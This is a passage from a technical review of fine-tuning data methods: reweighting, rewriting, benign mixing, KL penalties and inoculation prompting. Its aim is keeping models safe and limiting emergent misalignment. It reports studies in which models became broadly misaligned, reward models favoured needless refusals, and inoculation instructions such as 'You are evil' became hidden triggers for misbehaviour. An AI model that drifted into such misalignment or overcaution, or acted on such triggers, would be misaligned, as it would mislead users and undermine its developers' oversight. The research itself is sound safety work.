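In the two-parameter model, suppose the training prompts are A, with features (1,1), and D, with features (1,−1), both labeled "harmful". The validation set contains only prompt B, with features (0,1) and the label "harmless". At the start, the dot product with B's gradient is −0.25 for A's gradient and +0.25 for D's. A small gradient step on A would therefore raise the loss on B, while one on D would lower it, so A gets a weight of 0 and D a weight of 1.

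| Weights of A and D | P(harmful) on A | P(harmful) on D | P(harmful) on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.38 |

The learned weights improve the answer to B, but after this step the model has learned nothing about A, because the validation set has no example that would make learning A worthwhile.

### Protecting safety during fine-tuning

SEAL, which Shen and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses safe examples as the validation set. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, extend it with a method called S-BDS. Both methods avoid solving the inner problem by assuming that a large model could fit the weighted data almost perfectly. S-BDS then minimizes

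$$\frac{1-\gamma}{M}\sum_{i=1}^M \ell_i^{safe}(\theta) + \frac{\gamma}{N}\sum_{j=1}^N w_j\,\ell_j(\theta) + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^N \frac{w_j}{N}\ln\frac{w_j}{N}$$

over the model and the weights together, with the weights averaging 1. Each round trains the model on one safe example and one weighted candidate, then adjusts the weights to favor candidates with a low loss. For a fixed model, the best weights are proportional to $e^{-\gamma\ell_j/\lambda}$, the same form as FLOW's weights for easy examples. But here the model is also training on safe data, so a candidate that agrees with the safe data should tend to have a lower loss.

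S-BDS adds the last term to SEAL, which spreads the weights out. On a general instruction dataset, SEAL gave 42% of the total weight to 5% of the examples, while S-BDS gave them 13%. Both methods use the weights to rank examples and keep the best ones, and the ranking becomes unreliable when most weights are close to zero.

Shi and colleagues tested S-BDS on 25,000 medical questions with answers. A language model had revised 20,000 of the answers for safety, and the other 5,000 were original answers with high risk scores. The safe set was another 25,000 revised answers that clinicians had reviewed. Each selection method kept 80% of the candidates without using the risk scores. The table shows the percentage of answers to patients' questions that were safe and the score on HealthBench, a test of medical answers.

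| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B, safe | Llama, medical score | Qwen3-8B, safe | Qwen, medical score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 57.3 | 15.1 | 79.8 | 30.8 |
| Random 80% | 62.9 | 14.6 | 81.8 | 31.2 |
| SEAL | 64.7 | 18.9 | 82.6 | 31.3 |
| S-BDS | 69.3 | 19.0 | 85.6 | 31.8 |

S-BDS gave the safest models, but deleting a random fifth of the data also made Llama 5.6 points safer. Random deletion leaves the proportion of risky answers about the same, so that gain must come from shorter training or from chance, and it is larger than the 4.6-point gap between S-BDS and SEAL. The team used one random seed, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain. The safety labels seem fairly reliable, since clinicians agreed with the judge model on 88.8% of a sample.

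The researchers also varied the weight of the safety data, which combined the clinician-reviewed answers with the examples S-BDS had selected. They drew a set share of the training examples from this data and the rest from 50,000 unscreened medical answers, and kept the number of training steps the same.

| Share from safety data | Llama, safe | Llama, medical score | Qwen, safe | Qwen, medical score |
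|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.0 | 19.9 | 69.7 | 33.5 |
| 25% | 42.7 | 20.5 | 71.9 | 33.9 |
| 50% | 55.6 | 21.3 | 78.5 | 34.2 |
| 75% | 64.2 | 20.1 | 82.6 | 33.2 |
| 100% | 74.7 | 19.8 | 86.3 | 33.0 |

Safety rose steadily with the weight, unlike the misaligned answers in Dubiński and colleagues' insecure-code mixtures. Shi and colleagues describe a trade-off between safety and medical ability above 50%, but it is very small, with medical scores at 100% within half a point of those at 0%. The safety examples are also medical answers, so upweighting them takes away little medical training. A developer whose safety examples are unrelated to the task would probably lose more ability at that task.

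### Is learning the weights better than mixing?

Drawing a fixed share from trusted data is called direct mixing, and it is much simpler than a bilevel method. Xiao, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Bilevel Data Curation for LLM Fine-tuning*, prove that the bilevel solution has a lower validation loss once the untrusted data have more than a certain share of the total weight. The threshold is

$$\frac{\Delta_{sft}}{\Delta_{sft}+\Delta_{val}}$$

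where $\Delta_{sft}$ is the extra validation loss of a model that fits the untrusted data best, and $\Delta_{val}$ is the loss on the untrusted data of a model that fits the validation set best. If these are 0.1 and 0.4, mixing does worse whenever the untrusted data have over 20% of the weight. They also prove that the bilevel solution puts all its weight on useful examples, meaning ones that a model can fit perfectly while still being optimal on the validation set.

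The proofs assume that the model can fit every untrusted example perfectly. Any set of positive weights then leads to the same solutions, as in the earlier results on interpolation, so the whole advantage comes from weights of exactly 0. The softmax in these methods reaches 0 only in the limit. In practice, developers give the lowest-ranked examples a weight of 0 by deleting them, as Shi and colleagues did.

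Downweighting a bad response also discards its question, which could have been useful with a better response. Xiao and colleagues therefore have the current model write new responses instead.

*Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* (2026) computes weights without training the model at all. It represents every example by the activations in the last layer of the original, safety-trained model, then chooses the weights that minimize

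$$(1-\lambda)\,OT(P_w, Q) - \lambda\,OT(P_w, M)$$

$P_w$ is the weighted training data, $Q$ is a small set of safe examples from the same task, and $M$ is a general set of harmful examples. $OT$ is the optimal transport distance, the least total movement needed to turn one collection of points into another. The weights therefore bring the training data closer to the safe examples and farther from the harmful ones. Like a probe, this method could miss harmful data that look harmless.

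The method keeps the examples with the largest weights, then fine-tunes on them with new weights proportional to $e^{w_i}$. The original weights add up to 1, so in a dataset of 5,000 examples the average is 0.0002. Even an example with 50 times the average weight would get only about 1% more weight than an average example after this step. If the trainer follows the published formula, nearly all the benefit must come from choosing which examples to keep.

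### When a lower validation loss doesn't help

All bilevel methods rely on the validation loss to represent what the developer wants. Li, Liu and Xing (2025), in *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, tested whether a lower validation loss also led to better results on other tests. They gave one weight to each domain, such as math or safety, instead of one to each example. To avoid training a model for every possible mixture, they predicted the validation loss in domain $i$ with the formula

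$$L_i \approx C_i\big(N_i + k_i(N-N_i)^{\alpha_i}\big)^{-\beta_i} + E_i$$

where $N_i$ is the amount of data from that domain and $N$ is the total. The term with $k_i$ counts data from other domains at a discount. They fitted the constants on small training runs, then solved for the mixture with the lowest total loss.

On the Orca instruction data, the optimized mixture didn't make models better or safer overall. The table shows validation perplexity, which falls as the loss falls, and the average score on two multiple-choice tests of toxicity and truthfulness.

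| Mixture | Llama 3.1 70B, perplexity | Llama, safety | Qwen2.5-32B, perplexity | Qwen, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original proportions | 1.668 | 51.1 | 1.666 | 55.9 |
| Equal tokens per domain | 1.666 | 49.4 | 1.666 | 58.5 |
| Equal examples per domain | 1.644 | 41.9 | 1.649 | 59.9 |
| Optimized | 1.643 | 44.3 | 1.649 | 54.6 |

On Llama, the two mixtures with the lowest perplexity had the lowest safety scores. On Qwen, two mixtures tied for the lowest perplexity, and one had the best safety score while the other had the worst. The perplexities differ by less than 2%, so the models could still differ considerably in other ways. Li, Liu and Xing also note that the validation data didn't resemble the tests, and that the Orca domains are sources of data rather than skills.

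The results were better on the Tulu 3 data, where each domain is a skill with a matching test. Optimizing the mixture raised Llama 70B's average score from 61.1 to 63.8 and its safety score from 47.4 to 52.7. But its score for following precise instructions fell from 65.3 to 51.2, even though its perplexity on held-out examples of that skill improved. The new mixture raised that skill's share from 2% to 16% by repeating the same examples, which may have caused overfitting.

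### Susceptibilities

Patterning replaces the single validation loss with several measured quantities and a requested change in each. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) present it as the reverse of interpretability, the study of what a trained model has learned and how it works internally. Patterning means choosing a result and then working out which data would produce it.

The method needs to know how each quantity responds to each example's weight. This response is a susceptibility, and it describes an average over many models near the trained one. To generate those models, researchers continue gradient descent from the trained model with random noise added and a constant pull back toward the starting point. The pull aside, a model with parameters $\theta$ appears in this collection with a probability proportional to

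$$e^{-\beta\sum_j \rho_j \ell_j(\theta)}$$

where $\rho_j$ is the weight of example $j$ and $\beta$ sets how strongly the collection favors models that fit the data. Raising $\rho_j$ makes models that fit example $j$ well more common. If $\langle\phi_i\rangle$ is the average of quantity $i$ over the collection, differentiating it gives

$$\frac{\partial \langle\phi_i\rangle}{\partial \rho_j} = -\beta\,\text{Cov}(\phi_i, \ell_j)$$

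The covariance is negative if $\phi_i$ tends to be high in models where $\ell_j$ is low. For example, suppose there are two equally common models. One has a loss of 0.2 on example $j$ and a $\phi_i$ of 1.0, and the other has a loss of 0.6 and a $\phi_i$ of 0.6. The covariance is −0.04, so upweighting example $j$ raises $\phi_i$. Researchers can estimate every response from the same collection of models, without retraining or inverting the curvature.

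Because upweighting one example downweights the rest, the susceptibility subtracts the average loss $L$:

$$\chi_{ij} = -\text{Cov}(\phi_i,\; \ell_j - L)$$

These numbers form a matrix $\chi$ with one row for each measured quantity and one column for each training example.

### From the matrix to the weights

To first order, changing the weights shifts the measured quantities by $\chi$ times the vector of weight changes, up to a constant factor. The developer specifies the wanted shifts as a vector $d\mu$ and has to solve for the weights. Many solutions exist, since there are far more examples than quantities. The pseudoinverse $\chi^+$ picks the one with the smallest total squared change:

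$$\rho_j = 1 + \alpha\,(\chi^+ d\mu)_j, \qquad \chi^+ = \chi^\top(\chi\chi^\top)^{-1}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. Suppose there are two quantities and three examples, with

$$\chi = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & -1 \\ 0 & 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Upweighting example 1 raises the first quantity, upweighting example 2 raises the second, and upweighting example 3 lowers both. To raise only the first quantity, the developer sets $d\mu = (1, 0)$, which gives $\chi^+d\mu = (2/3, -1/3, -1/3)$. With $\alpha = 1.5$, the weights are 2, 0.5 and 0.5. Downweighting example 3 raises both quantities, so the solution also downweights example 2 to cancel the increase in the second.

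The calculation can cancel side effects only on quantities that have a row in the matrix. Everything else is free to move.

### Experiments on small models

Wang and Murfet first used patterning to control an induction circuit, a group of attention heads that continue a repeated sequence. If "the cat" appears early in a text, the circuit helps the model predict "cat" after a later "the". They trained a two-layer language model with 3 million parameters and measured how much each attention head contributed to the loss. One of the main patterns in the matrix linked the circuit to particular tokens in the training text, mostly in repeated sequences.

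They then trained new models with a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4 on the loss of those tokens, using four seeds for each weight. A weight of 0 almost entirely prevented the circuit from forming. With weights of 2 and 4 it formed earlier, and models trained with a weight of 4 often had three induction heads instead of the usual one or two. The tokens chosen using the susceptibilities were evidently the right ones. But the experiment involved only one pattern, so it hardly tests the ability to balance several goals.

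The aim of a second experiment was to control which of two rules a model learned when both fit the training data equally well. Small transformers learned to judge whether a string of brackets was correctly matched. The training data left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order. A model could therefore learn either to check the nesting or just to count the brackets, and its answers to the missing strings showed which rule it had learned.

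Wang and Murfet measured each rule's local learning coefficient, which is lower when the parameters can vary more without raising the loss. In theory, training favors the rule with the lower coefficient. Strings that were almost correctly nested had a high susceptibility for the nesting rule, so adding more of them should push models toward counting. All 100 models trained on such data learned to count, and their average accuracy on the missing strings was 0.4%, compared with 31% for models trained on the original data.

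Adding strings with almost equal numbers of brackets raised the accuracy to 49.7%, also as intended. These strings were supposed to raise the coefficient of the counting rule, but they lowered the coefficients of both rules, and the nesting rule's fell much more. The theory therefore predicted the direction in which the models would move, but not the reason. The experiment is also only indirect evidence about weighting, because it added new synthetic strings instead of changing the weights of existing ones.

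### Correcting a reward model's bias

The first large test of patterning is Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*. They applied it to a reward model, which scores responses so that developers can train an assistant to produce ones with high scores. A reward model learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. If it gives them scores of $r^+$ and $r^-$, the loss on the pair is

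$$\ell = -\ln \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r^+-r^-)}}$$

Reward models tend to prefer long and heavily formatted responses. In public preference datasets, the longer response is chosen 56–63% of the time, and training amplifies this imbalance.

RM-Bench, a test for reward models, measures the bias using responses that each come in a short version, a detailed version, and a detailed version with formatting. The correct response has the more elaborate style in Easy comparisons, the same style as the wrong response in Normal comparisons, and the less elaborate style in Hard comparisons. A reward model that judged only content would do about equally well on all three kinds of comparison.

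Wang, Donoway and Murfet trained Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, on 74,508 preference pairs. It scored 87.6% on Easy comparisons but only 42.4% on Hard ones. They then used the losses on Easy, Normal and Hard comparisons as the measured quantities and set $d\mu = (2, -1, -2)$, aiming for a higher loss on Easy comparisons and a lower one on Normal and Hard ones. They trained a new model on the same pairs with the computed weights.

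Accuracy on Hard comparisons rose by 14.2 points, averaged over five seeds, and accuracy on Easy ones fell by 14.0. The gap between them shrank from 45 points to 17, so the model relied much less on style. Accuracy on Normal comparisons fell by 1.5 points, so the model did not get better at judging content. Hard accuracy rose by 36.0 points for chat and 13.7 for math, but by only 0.3 for code.

The weights correlated only weakly (−0.23) with the difference in length between the two responses. In pairs of similar length, formatting had almost no relation to the weight, although RM-Bench tests for both length and formatting bias. The team also tried weights that depended only on length, which raised Hard accuracy by 30 points but cut Easy accuracy by 41 points and accuracy on another test, RewardBench 2, by 9.4 points. The length-based weights made a much stronger change than patterning did,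 so the comparison doesn't rule out that a milder length rule would work as well as patterning.

### The side effect on refusals

RM-Bench includes harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. The correct response answers the question and the wrong one refuses. On the Easy version of these comparisons, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%, which is about chance.

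Some drop in accuracy was likely, because a full answer is usually longer than a refusal and the weights had trained the model to disfavor length. But accuracy also fell by 16.8 points when the styles matched. The model had become more favorable to needless refusals, an unintended shift.

To find the cause, Wang, Donoway and Murfet looked for training pairs with the same structure and found 2,112 in which the rejected response was a refusal and the chosen one was a real answer at least twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset, and 27% of them had negative weights. Length explained about 60% of the difference, since other pairs with a chosen response at least twice as long had an average weight of 0.56.

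Nearly all of the 2,112 pairs came from a part of the data that teaches models to answer harmless requests that are worded suspiciously. Patterning had therefore weakened or reversed much of the training against over-refusal.

The researchers reset these weights to 1, kept all the others and trained again. The drop in accuracy on the Easy refusal comparisons shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3, and the gain on Hard comparisons overall rose slightly to 14.6. So the weights on less than 3% of the data caused about two thirds of the drop. Some of the reset weights had been negative, so the test doesn't separate the effect of weakening a lesson from the effect of teaching its opposite.

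### A target with fifteen parts

The original target averaged over all subjects, which could mask a large loss on one small group of questions. Wang, Donoway and Murfet therefore measured Easy, Normal and Hard losses separately for chat, code, math, harmful requests and harmless requests that sound alarming. The new target for each was to raise the Easy loss, lower the Hard loss by the same amount, and leave the Normal loss unchanged. The table shows accuracy in percent.

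| Weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy, refusal questions | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 96.3 | 77.4 |
| Three-part target | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 52.2 | 76.0 |
| Three-part target, 2,112 weights reset | 76.7 | 70.7 | 57.0 | 83.0 | 76.0 |
| Fifteen-part target | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 94.6 | 73.1 |

The fifteen-part target nearly removed the side effect, and the weights no longer had a clear relation to length. But the gain on Hard comparisons was smaller, and accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 4.3 points instead of 1.4. Adding rows to the matrix protects more quantities but may fit the weights more closely to one benchmark at the expense of others. Resetting 2,112 weights by hand gave better results on Hard comparisons and RewardBench 2, but did not fully fix the problem with refusals.

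The weights also don't measure an example's quality. One large part of the dataset pairs good answers with garbled ones, and training on it lowered most of the benchmark losses. Patterning still downweighted it under the fifteen-part target, because it helped more with Easy comparisons than with Hard ones. Patterning gave above-average weights to a separate set of pairs that other researchers had built to counter style bias.

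### Negative weights and large changes

With the three-part target, 5.3% of all pairs had negative weights, and with the fifteen-part target 18.1% did. For these pairs, Wang, Donoway and Murfet swapped the chosen and rejected responses and used the size of the weight. This isn't quite the same as a negative weight. If the original pair has a score gap of $f = r^+ - r^-$, then

$$\nabla \ell_{swapped} = -e^{f}\,\nabla \ell$$

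When the model prefers the chosen response by 2 points, the swapped pair pushes 7.4 times as hard as the negative weight would. When the model prefers the rejected response by 2 points, the swapped pair pushes 0.14 times as hard. Swapping is safer in one respect, because its push fades once the model has learned the reversed preference, while a negative weight would keep widening the gap indefinitely. Swapping isn't possible in SFT, so patterning would have to handle negative weights there another way.

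Negative weights appear because the requested changes are far too large for the linear theory. At the strengths used, the requested shifts in the losses were about as large as the losses themselves. The matrix therefore gives only a direction, and the researchers found the strength by trial and error. A gentler setting with a slightly different target raised Hard accuracy by 9.2 points with almost no loss on RewardBench 2. In a single run, this setting still cut accuracy on the Easy refusal questions by 24.9 points, so reducing the strength shrank the side effect but did not remove it.

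### Cost, transfer and testing

Estimating the matrix took about 2,000 hours on B200s, which are among Nvidia's fastest chips. Shi and colleagues needed only 7 to 8 hours on a consumer graphics card to select their medical data and train the final model, but they used LoRA and a third as many examples. Once the matrix exists, a developer can calculate weights for a new target with little further computation, but has to retrain the model to test them.

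Computing the weights is easier to justify if they can be reused for other models. With the three-part weights from Gemma 2 9B, Hard accuracy rose by 16.0 points on Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 on Gemma 2 27B, but by only 2.8 (standard error 1.6) on Llama 3.1 8B. Paulo and colleagues, by contrast, found no consistent advantage in using influence scores from the same model family. Their goal was different, though, and a preference for long answers may depend on the data similarly across Gemma models. For this kind of bias, computing weights on a small model for a larger one in the same family therefore looks promising.

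The 14.2-point gain probably overstates what a developer could expect on new comparisons, because RM-Bench both defined the target and measured the result. The weights could partly fit RM-Bench's 1,327 prompts rather than style bias in general. RewardBench 2 is more independent, but the researchers consulted it when choosing the target and the strength. They could check for overfitting by computing the weights from half of the RM-Bench prompts and testing on the other half.

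The study also did not train an assistant with the reweighted reward model. Such an assistant might write shorter answers, refuse more harmless requests, or find some other way to earn high scores. Checking this would require training assistants with the original and reweighted reward models and comparing their behavior.

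## Rewriting or counterbalancing examples instead of reweighting them

Even carefully computed weights can only strengthen or weaken what the examples already teach. A developer can instead write a new response to the same prompt, or leave the example unchanged and add something to the training that limits how far its effect spreads.

### Length and direction

Rewriting an example's response changes the direction of its gradient, whereas a positive weight only scales it. In the two-parameter model, one step on prompt A with the label "harmful" raises the probability of a harmful answer to the unrelated prompt B from 0.50 to 0.62. Deleting A leaves that probability at 0.50. Relabeling A as "harmless" reverses the gradient and lowers the probability to 0.38, which would require a negative weight on the original example. In a language model, the new gradient is rarely an exact reversal, because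 a prompt has many possible responses.

Deleting examples also shrinks the dataset, which cancels part of the benefit. Suppose 100 bad examples each push a behavior up by 1 and 100 neutral examples have no effect, so the average push is 0.5. Deleting 25 of the bad examples lowers the average only to 75/175, or 0.43. If a corrected example pushes the behavior down by 1, correcting those 25 instead lowers the average to (75 − 25)/200, or 0.25.

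### Reweighting and rewriting the same examples

Luo and colleagues, in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, compared the two approaches on abstention, declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They fine-tuned four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on 64,000 examples from the Tulu 3 collection. They used EK-FAC to score how much each example raised the probability of short abstentions on 300 separate questions. They then selected the 1,600 highest-scoring and 1,600 lowest-scoring examples, each group being 2.5% of the data.

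They deleted each set, doubled its weight or replaced its responses, then retrained from the same base model with the data in the same order. The replacement responses came from a pool of 80 generic abstentions or a pool of 20 generic statements of willingness to comply.

Deleting or doubling the chosen examples had weak effects that changed during training and sometimes went the wrong way. Neither reliably worked better than deleting or doubling random examples. Other weights produced no consistent relation between the weight and the effect, and neither did choosing 800 or 3,200 examples instead of 1,600. Rewriting examples raised or lowered abstention as intended, and rewriting more of them generally had a larger effect. The table shows the percentage of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained after the team inserted abstentions.

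| Model | No change | Random examples | Highest scores | Lowest scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 47.5 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.0 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 46.9 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

The random control was needed because inserting 1,600 abstentions anywhere could teach a model to abstain. The control had a much smaller effect, so the influence scores were useful for choosing where to intervene. One low-scoring prompt asked whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know", and the original response compared them anyway. Replacing such a response with an abstention removes training against abstaining and adds training in favor of it.

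Rewriting high-scoring examples often caused a large rise early in training that later shrank, while the effect of rewriting low-scoring examples tended to keep growing. Gemma was an exception, because rewriting the high-scoring examples had the larger final effect.

The models became somewhat too cautious. In OLMo 2 7B, the share of abstentions that were appropriate fell from 77% to 68% after the team rewrote the low-scoring examples, although overall accuracy hardly changed. Most of the gain was on questions with no known answer or a false premise, the two kinds the team had mainly used to compute the scores.

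The team repeated the experiment on OLMo 2 7B with refusals of harmful requests. The table gives two of its safety scores in percent.

| Change to the training data | WildJailbreak | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2 | 84.1 |
| Highest scores, weight doubled | 77.9 | 81.6 |
| Lowest scores, deleted | 78.4 | 82.5 |
| Highest scores, refusals inserted | 88.0 | 85.9 |
| Random examples, refusals inserted | 79.5 | 84.4 |
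| Highest scores, compliance inserted | 33.4 | 41.6 |
| Random examples, compliance inserted | 34.6 | 63.1 |

Both weight changes should have strengthened refusal, but the scores fell slightly. Inserting refusals worked better, but it lowered the score on XSTest, which checks for needless refusals of harmless requests, from 51.6% to 25.2%. Inserting compliance into random examples weakened safety on WildJailbreak almost as much as inserting it into the selected ones. For weakening safety, the new responses can therefore matter much more than which examples receive them.

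### Correcting harmful examples

Luo and colleagues inserted generic sentences that did not address the question, whereas a real correction answers it properly. In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) compared correction with deletion on 6,849 examples of bad medical advice, mixed with the same number of ordinary conversations.

Epifano fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on the mixture, using the same number of steps and three seeds in every condition. Epifano picked the bad examples to change at random, and another language model wrote the corrections. The table shows the misalignment rate on 56 questions, in percent.

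| Share of bad examples changed | Deleted | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5 | 28.5 |
| 10% | 28.4 | 24.8 |
| 25% | 26.8 | 19.5 |
| 50% | 26.3 | 14.1 |

Correction did more than dilute the bad advice. Correcting a quarter of the bad examples led to less misalignment than deleting half of them (19.5% against 26.3%), even though it left a larger share of bad examples in the data (37.5% against 33%).

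Correcting a quarter of the examples also raised the quality of answers to new medical questions by 17 points on a 100-point scale, while deletion raised it by 4.5. Correction worked better than deletion on Gemma 4 12B and on bad financial advice too. All these runs trained a very small adapter on a single layer, so the effect's size may differ in ordinary fine-tuning.

Several controls tested which part of the correction mattered. Rewording 10% of the bad examples without changing the advice left misalignment at 29.6%, so new wording alone didn't seem to help. Deleting a quarter of the bad examples and adding correct answers to new medical questions gave 23.1% misalignment, about halfway between the rates for deletion and correction.

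After the deletion, one control added answers to questions about subjects like bicycles and pets. Model-written answers lowered misalignment to 21.8%, while the accepted human answers to the same questions left it at 26.3%. Epifano attributes the benefit to correct content. But most accepted human answers are presumably correct too, so part of the benefit may come from text that sounds like a careful AI assistant.

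Corrections also worked after training, though repairing a model evidently doesn't require correcting the particular examples that misled it. Epifano continued training the misaligned models for 107 steps, and misalignment fell from 28.5% to 2.4% with the corrections and to 2.5% with correct answers to other medical questions. Ordinary conversations with answers of similar length lowered it only to 14.9%. In a small project, *Emergent Misalignment & Realignment*, Tennant, Timm and colleagues realigned a misaligned Llama with questions and answers expressing optimism about AI.

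Influence scores were less useful here than in Luo and colleagues' experiments. Correcting the 685 examples with the highest scores gave a misalignment rate of 25.1%, about the same as correcting 685 random examples from the whole mixture (25.7%). Correcting the 685 that a language-model judge rated most harmful gave 22.3%. The misaligned answers used to compute the scores may have been a poor target, since 67 of the 71 were replies to a single question about gender roles.

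### Mixing in benign examples

A company that lets customers fine-tune its models often can't correct their data, but it can add examples of its own or change the loss or the prompts. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2025) compares these defenses on insecure code and on bad legal, medical and security advice.

They wanted a defense that prevents broad misalignment but still lets the model learn the customer's narrow task, even when that task is harmful. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-7B as percentages, averaged over the four datasets. They trained only one model per setting, so small differences are weak evidence.

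| Defense | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers in the training domain | Incoherent answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 35.7 | 18.1 |
| Random benign examples | 2.2 | 35.5 | 18.5 |
| Selected benign examples | 1.0 | 36.3 | 13.4 |
| Divergence penalty | 1.6 | 19.2 | 1.3 |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5 | 34.6 | 14.0 |

Benign examples work by making the broad solution costly. A model that becomes malicious in general fits the bad advice but predicts the benign responses poorly. The most useful benign examples are therefore those that a malicious model would predict worst. To find them, Kaczér and colleagues compared each example's average loss per token under an aligned model, $L_{al}$, with its average loss under several misaligned ones, $L_{mis}$:

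$$s = \frac{L_{mis} - L_{al}}{L_{al} + \varepsilon}$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps a very low $L_{al}$ from producing a huge score. An example with losses of 1.5 and 1.0 scores about 0.5. None of the misaligned models had trained on the dataset under test, so the method doesn't require knowing the harmful data in advance.

The highest-scoring examples included many refusals, which made the fine-tuned models less coherent, so the team filtered out the refusals. Adding selected examples equal to 5% of the training data then reduced broad misalignment by about 95% without weakening performance on the narrow task. Adding more random examples reduced misalignment further but, unlike adding the selected ones, made answers less coherent.

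Not all benign data works this well. Half of Epifano's original mixture was ordinary conversations, and 28.5% of the model's answers were still misaligned. The models and test questions differed, but the gap is large enough to suggest that which benign examples are used can matter more than how many.

Mixing can also hide misalignment. Models trained on the insecure-code mixtures gave misaligned answers only when questions asked for Python strings. Training on benign data after the insecure code, instead of mixing the two, left much less misalignment. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations, only 0.4% of its answers in the Python format were misaligned. That rate was still well above the rate on the standard questions, but far below the rate for the mixture with 20% insecure code, even though the mixture had a larger share of benign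 data.

Unrelated data can also reduce the traces that narrow training leaves inside a model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) compared models' activations on the first few words of random web text before and after narrow fine-tuning. The differences revealed the subject of the training data so clearly that an AI agent could identify the broad purpose of 91% of the 33 models. Adding a tenth as much ordinary web text to the training documents greatly weakened these traces. In Llama 3.2 1B they almost vanished, but the model also learned less of what the documents were meant to teach.

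### When aligned data cause the problem

Benign examples can teach a behavior that is harmful elsewhere. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, fine-tuned four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 examples in which choosing by sex was appropriate, such as breeding farm animals. They then asked the models similarly structured questions about people, for instance in hiring. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29–51%.

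Examples that recommended sharing research data had a similar effect on questions about users' private data, where misalignment reached 12% to 31%. The models stayed almost fully aligned on the usual emergent-misalignment questions, so a standard test would have missed the problem. Rewording the privacy questions lowered the rates, but not back to their starting levels.

Adding about 50 good answers to questions about private data reliably fixed the privacy problem, while adding up to 4,000 general safety examples did not. This fits the first-order formula, in which an added example cancels a shift only if its gradient overlaps with the affected answers. Choosing those 50 examples is hard, however, because the developer has to know where the behavior will spread.

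### Penalizing divergence from the original model

Instead of adding examples, a trainer can penalize the model for changing its predictions. The usual penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For one token, with $\pi$ the new model's probabilities and $\pi_0$ the original's, the penalized loss is

$$-\ln \pi(y) + \lambda \sum_v \pi(v)\ln\frac{\pi(v)}{\pi_0(v)}$$

Here $y$ is the token in the training response, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the value Kaczér and colleagues used, the penalty hardly affects a token that was already fairly likely under the original model. If the token's original probability is 0.5, training can still raise it to over 0.999. If its original probability is one in a million, the loss is lowest when training raises it to about 0.69. A response may need many such tokens, which would make its overall probability much lower.

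The penalty reduced broad misalignment to 1.6% and kept answers coherent, but it also nearly halved the misaligned answers in the training domain. It restricts useful changes as well as harmful ones. Kaczér and colleagues tested this by teaching models algebra in which the operators had swapped meanings. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three versions with swapped operators, while training with the penalty stayed at 0% or 1%.

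The penalty did not block every unfamiliar task. On questions in Faroese, which the original model could barely handle, accuracy was 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it. But the protection may not last. Soligo and colleagues used such a penalty to reach a narrow solution, and Kaczér and colleagues report that a little further training without it made the model broadly misaligned again.

### Inoculation prompting

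Inoculation prompting keeps the bad responses in the training data but adds an instruction that asks for them, such as the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The developer removes the instruction before using the model.

In the first-order formula, the instruction makes the bad response more likely before training, which shrinks the gradient. It also gives the model something specific to associate with the response, so less of what the model learns should carry over to prompts without the instruction.

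Suppose the two-parameter model gains a third feature for the instruction, with a parameter that starts at 2. The probability of a harmful answer to A then starts at 0.88 when the instruction is present. One training step raises the probability of a harmful answer to B without the instruction to only 0.53, instead of 0.62.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers et al.) tested the method in four settings and found that it reduced unwanted behaviors without much loss of useful skills. Instructions that brought out the behavior more strongly before training also prevented it better afterward, as the shrinking gradient would suggest. But safety-trained models often ignore such instructions. In *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), the standard instructions often failed to produce bad advice, so the researchers tried ten rewordings and got more misalignment by asking for a villainous advisor.

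This may be why the method worked only moderately in Kaczér and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model, where 11.5% of answers stayed misaligned. In their 32-billion-parameter model, it prevented broad misalignment much better but also interfered with the narrow task. Anthropic reports that the method reduced misalignment by 75% to 90% in reinforcement learning.

The main weakness is that the instruction can become a trigger. Tan and colleagues, in the other *Inoculation Prompting* paper, found that their inoculated insecure-code models behaved well by default but became misaligned when told "You are evil". Dubiński and colleagues got the same result with harmless instructions, such as telling GPT-4.1 to be "maximally truth-seeking". These instructions had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

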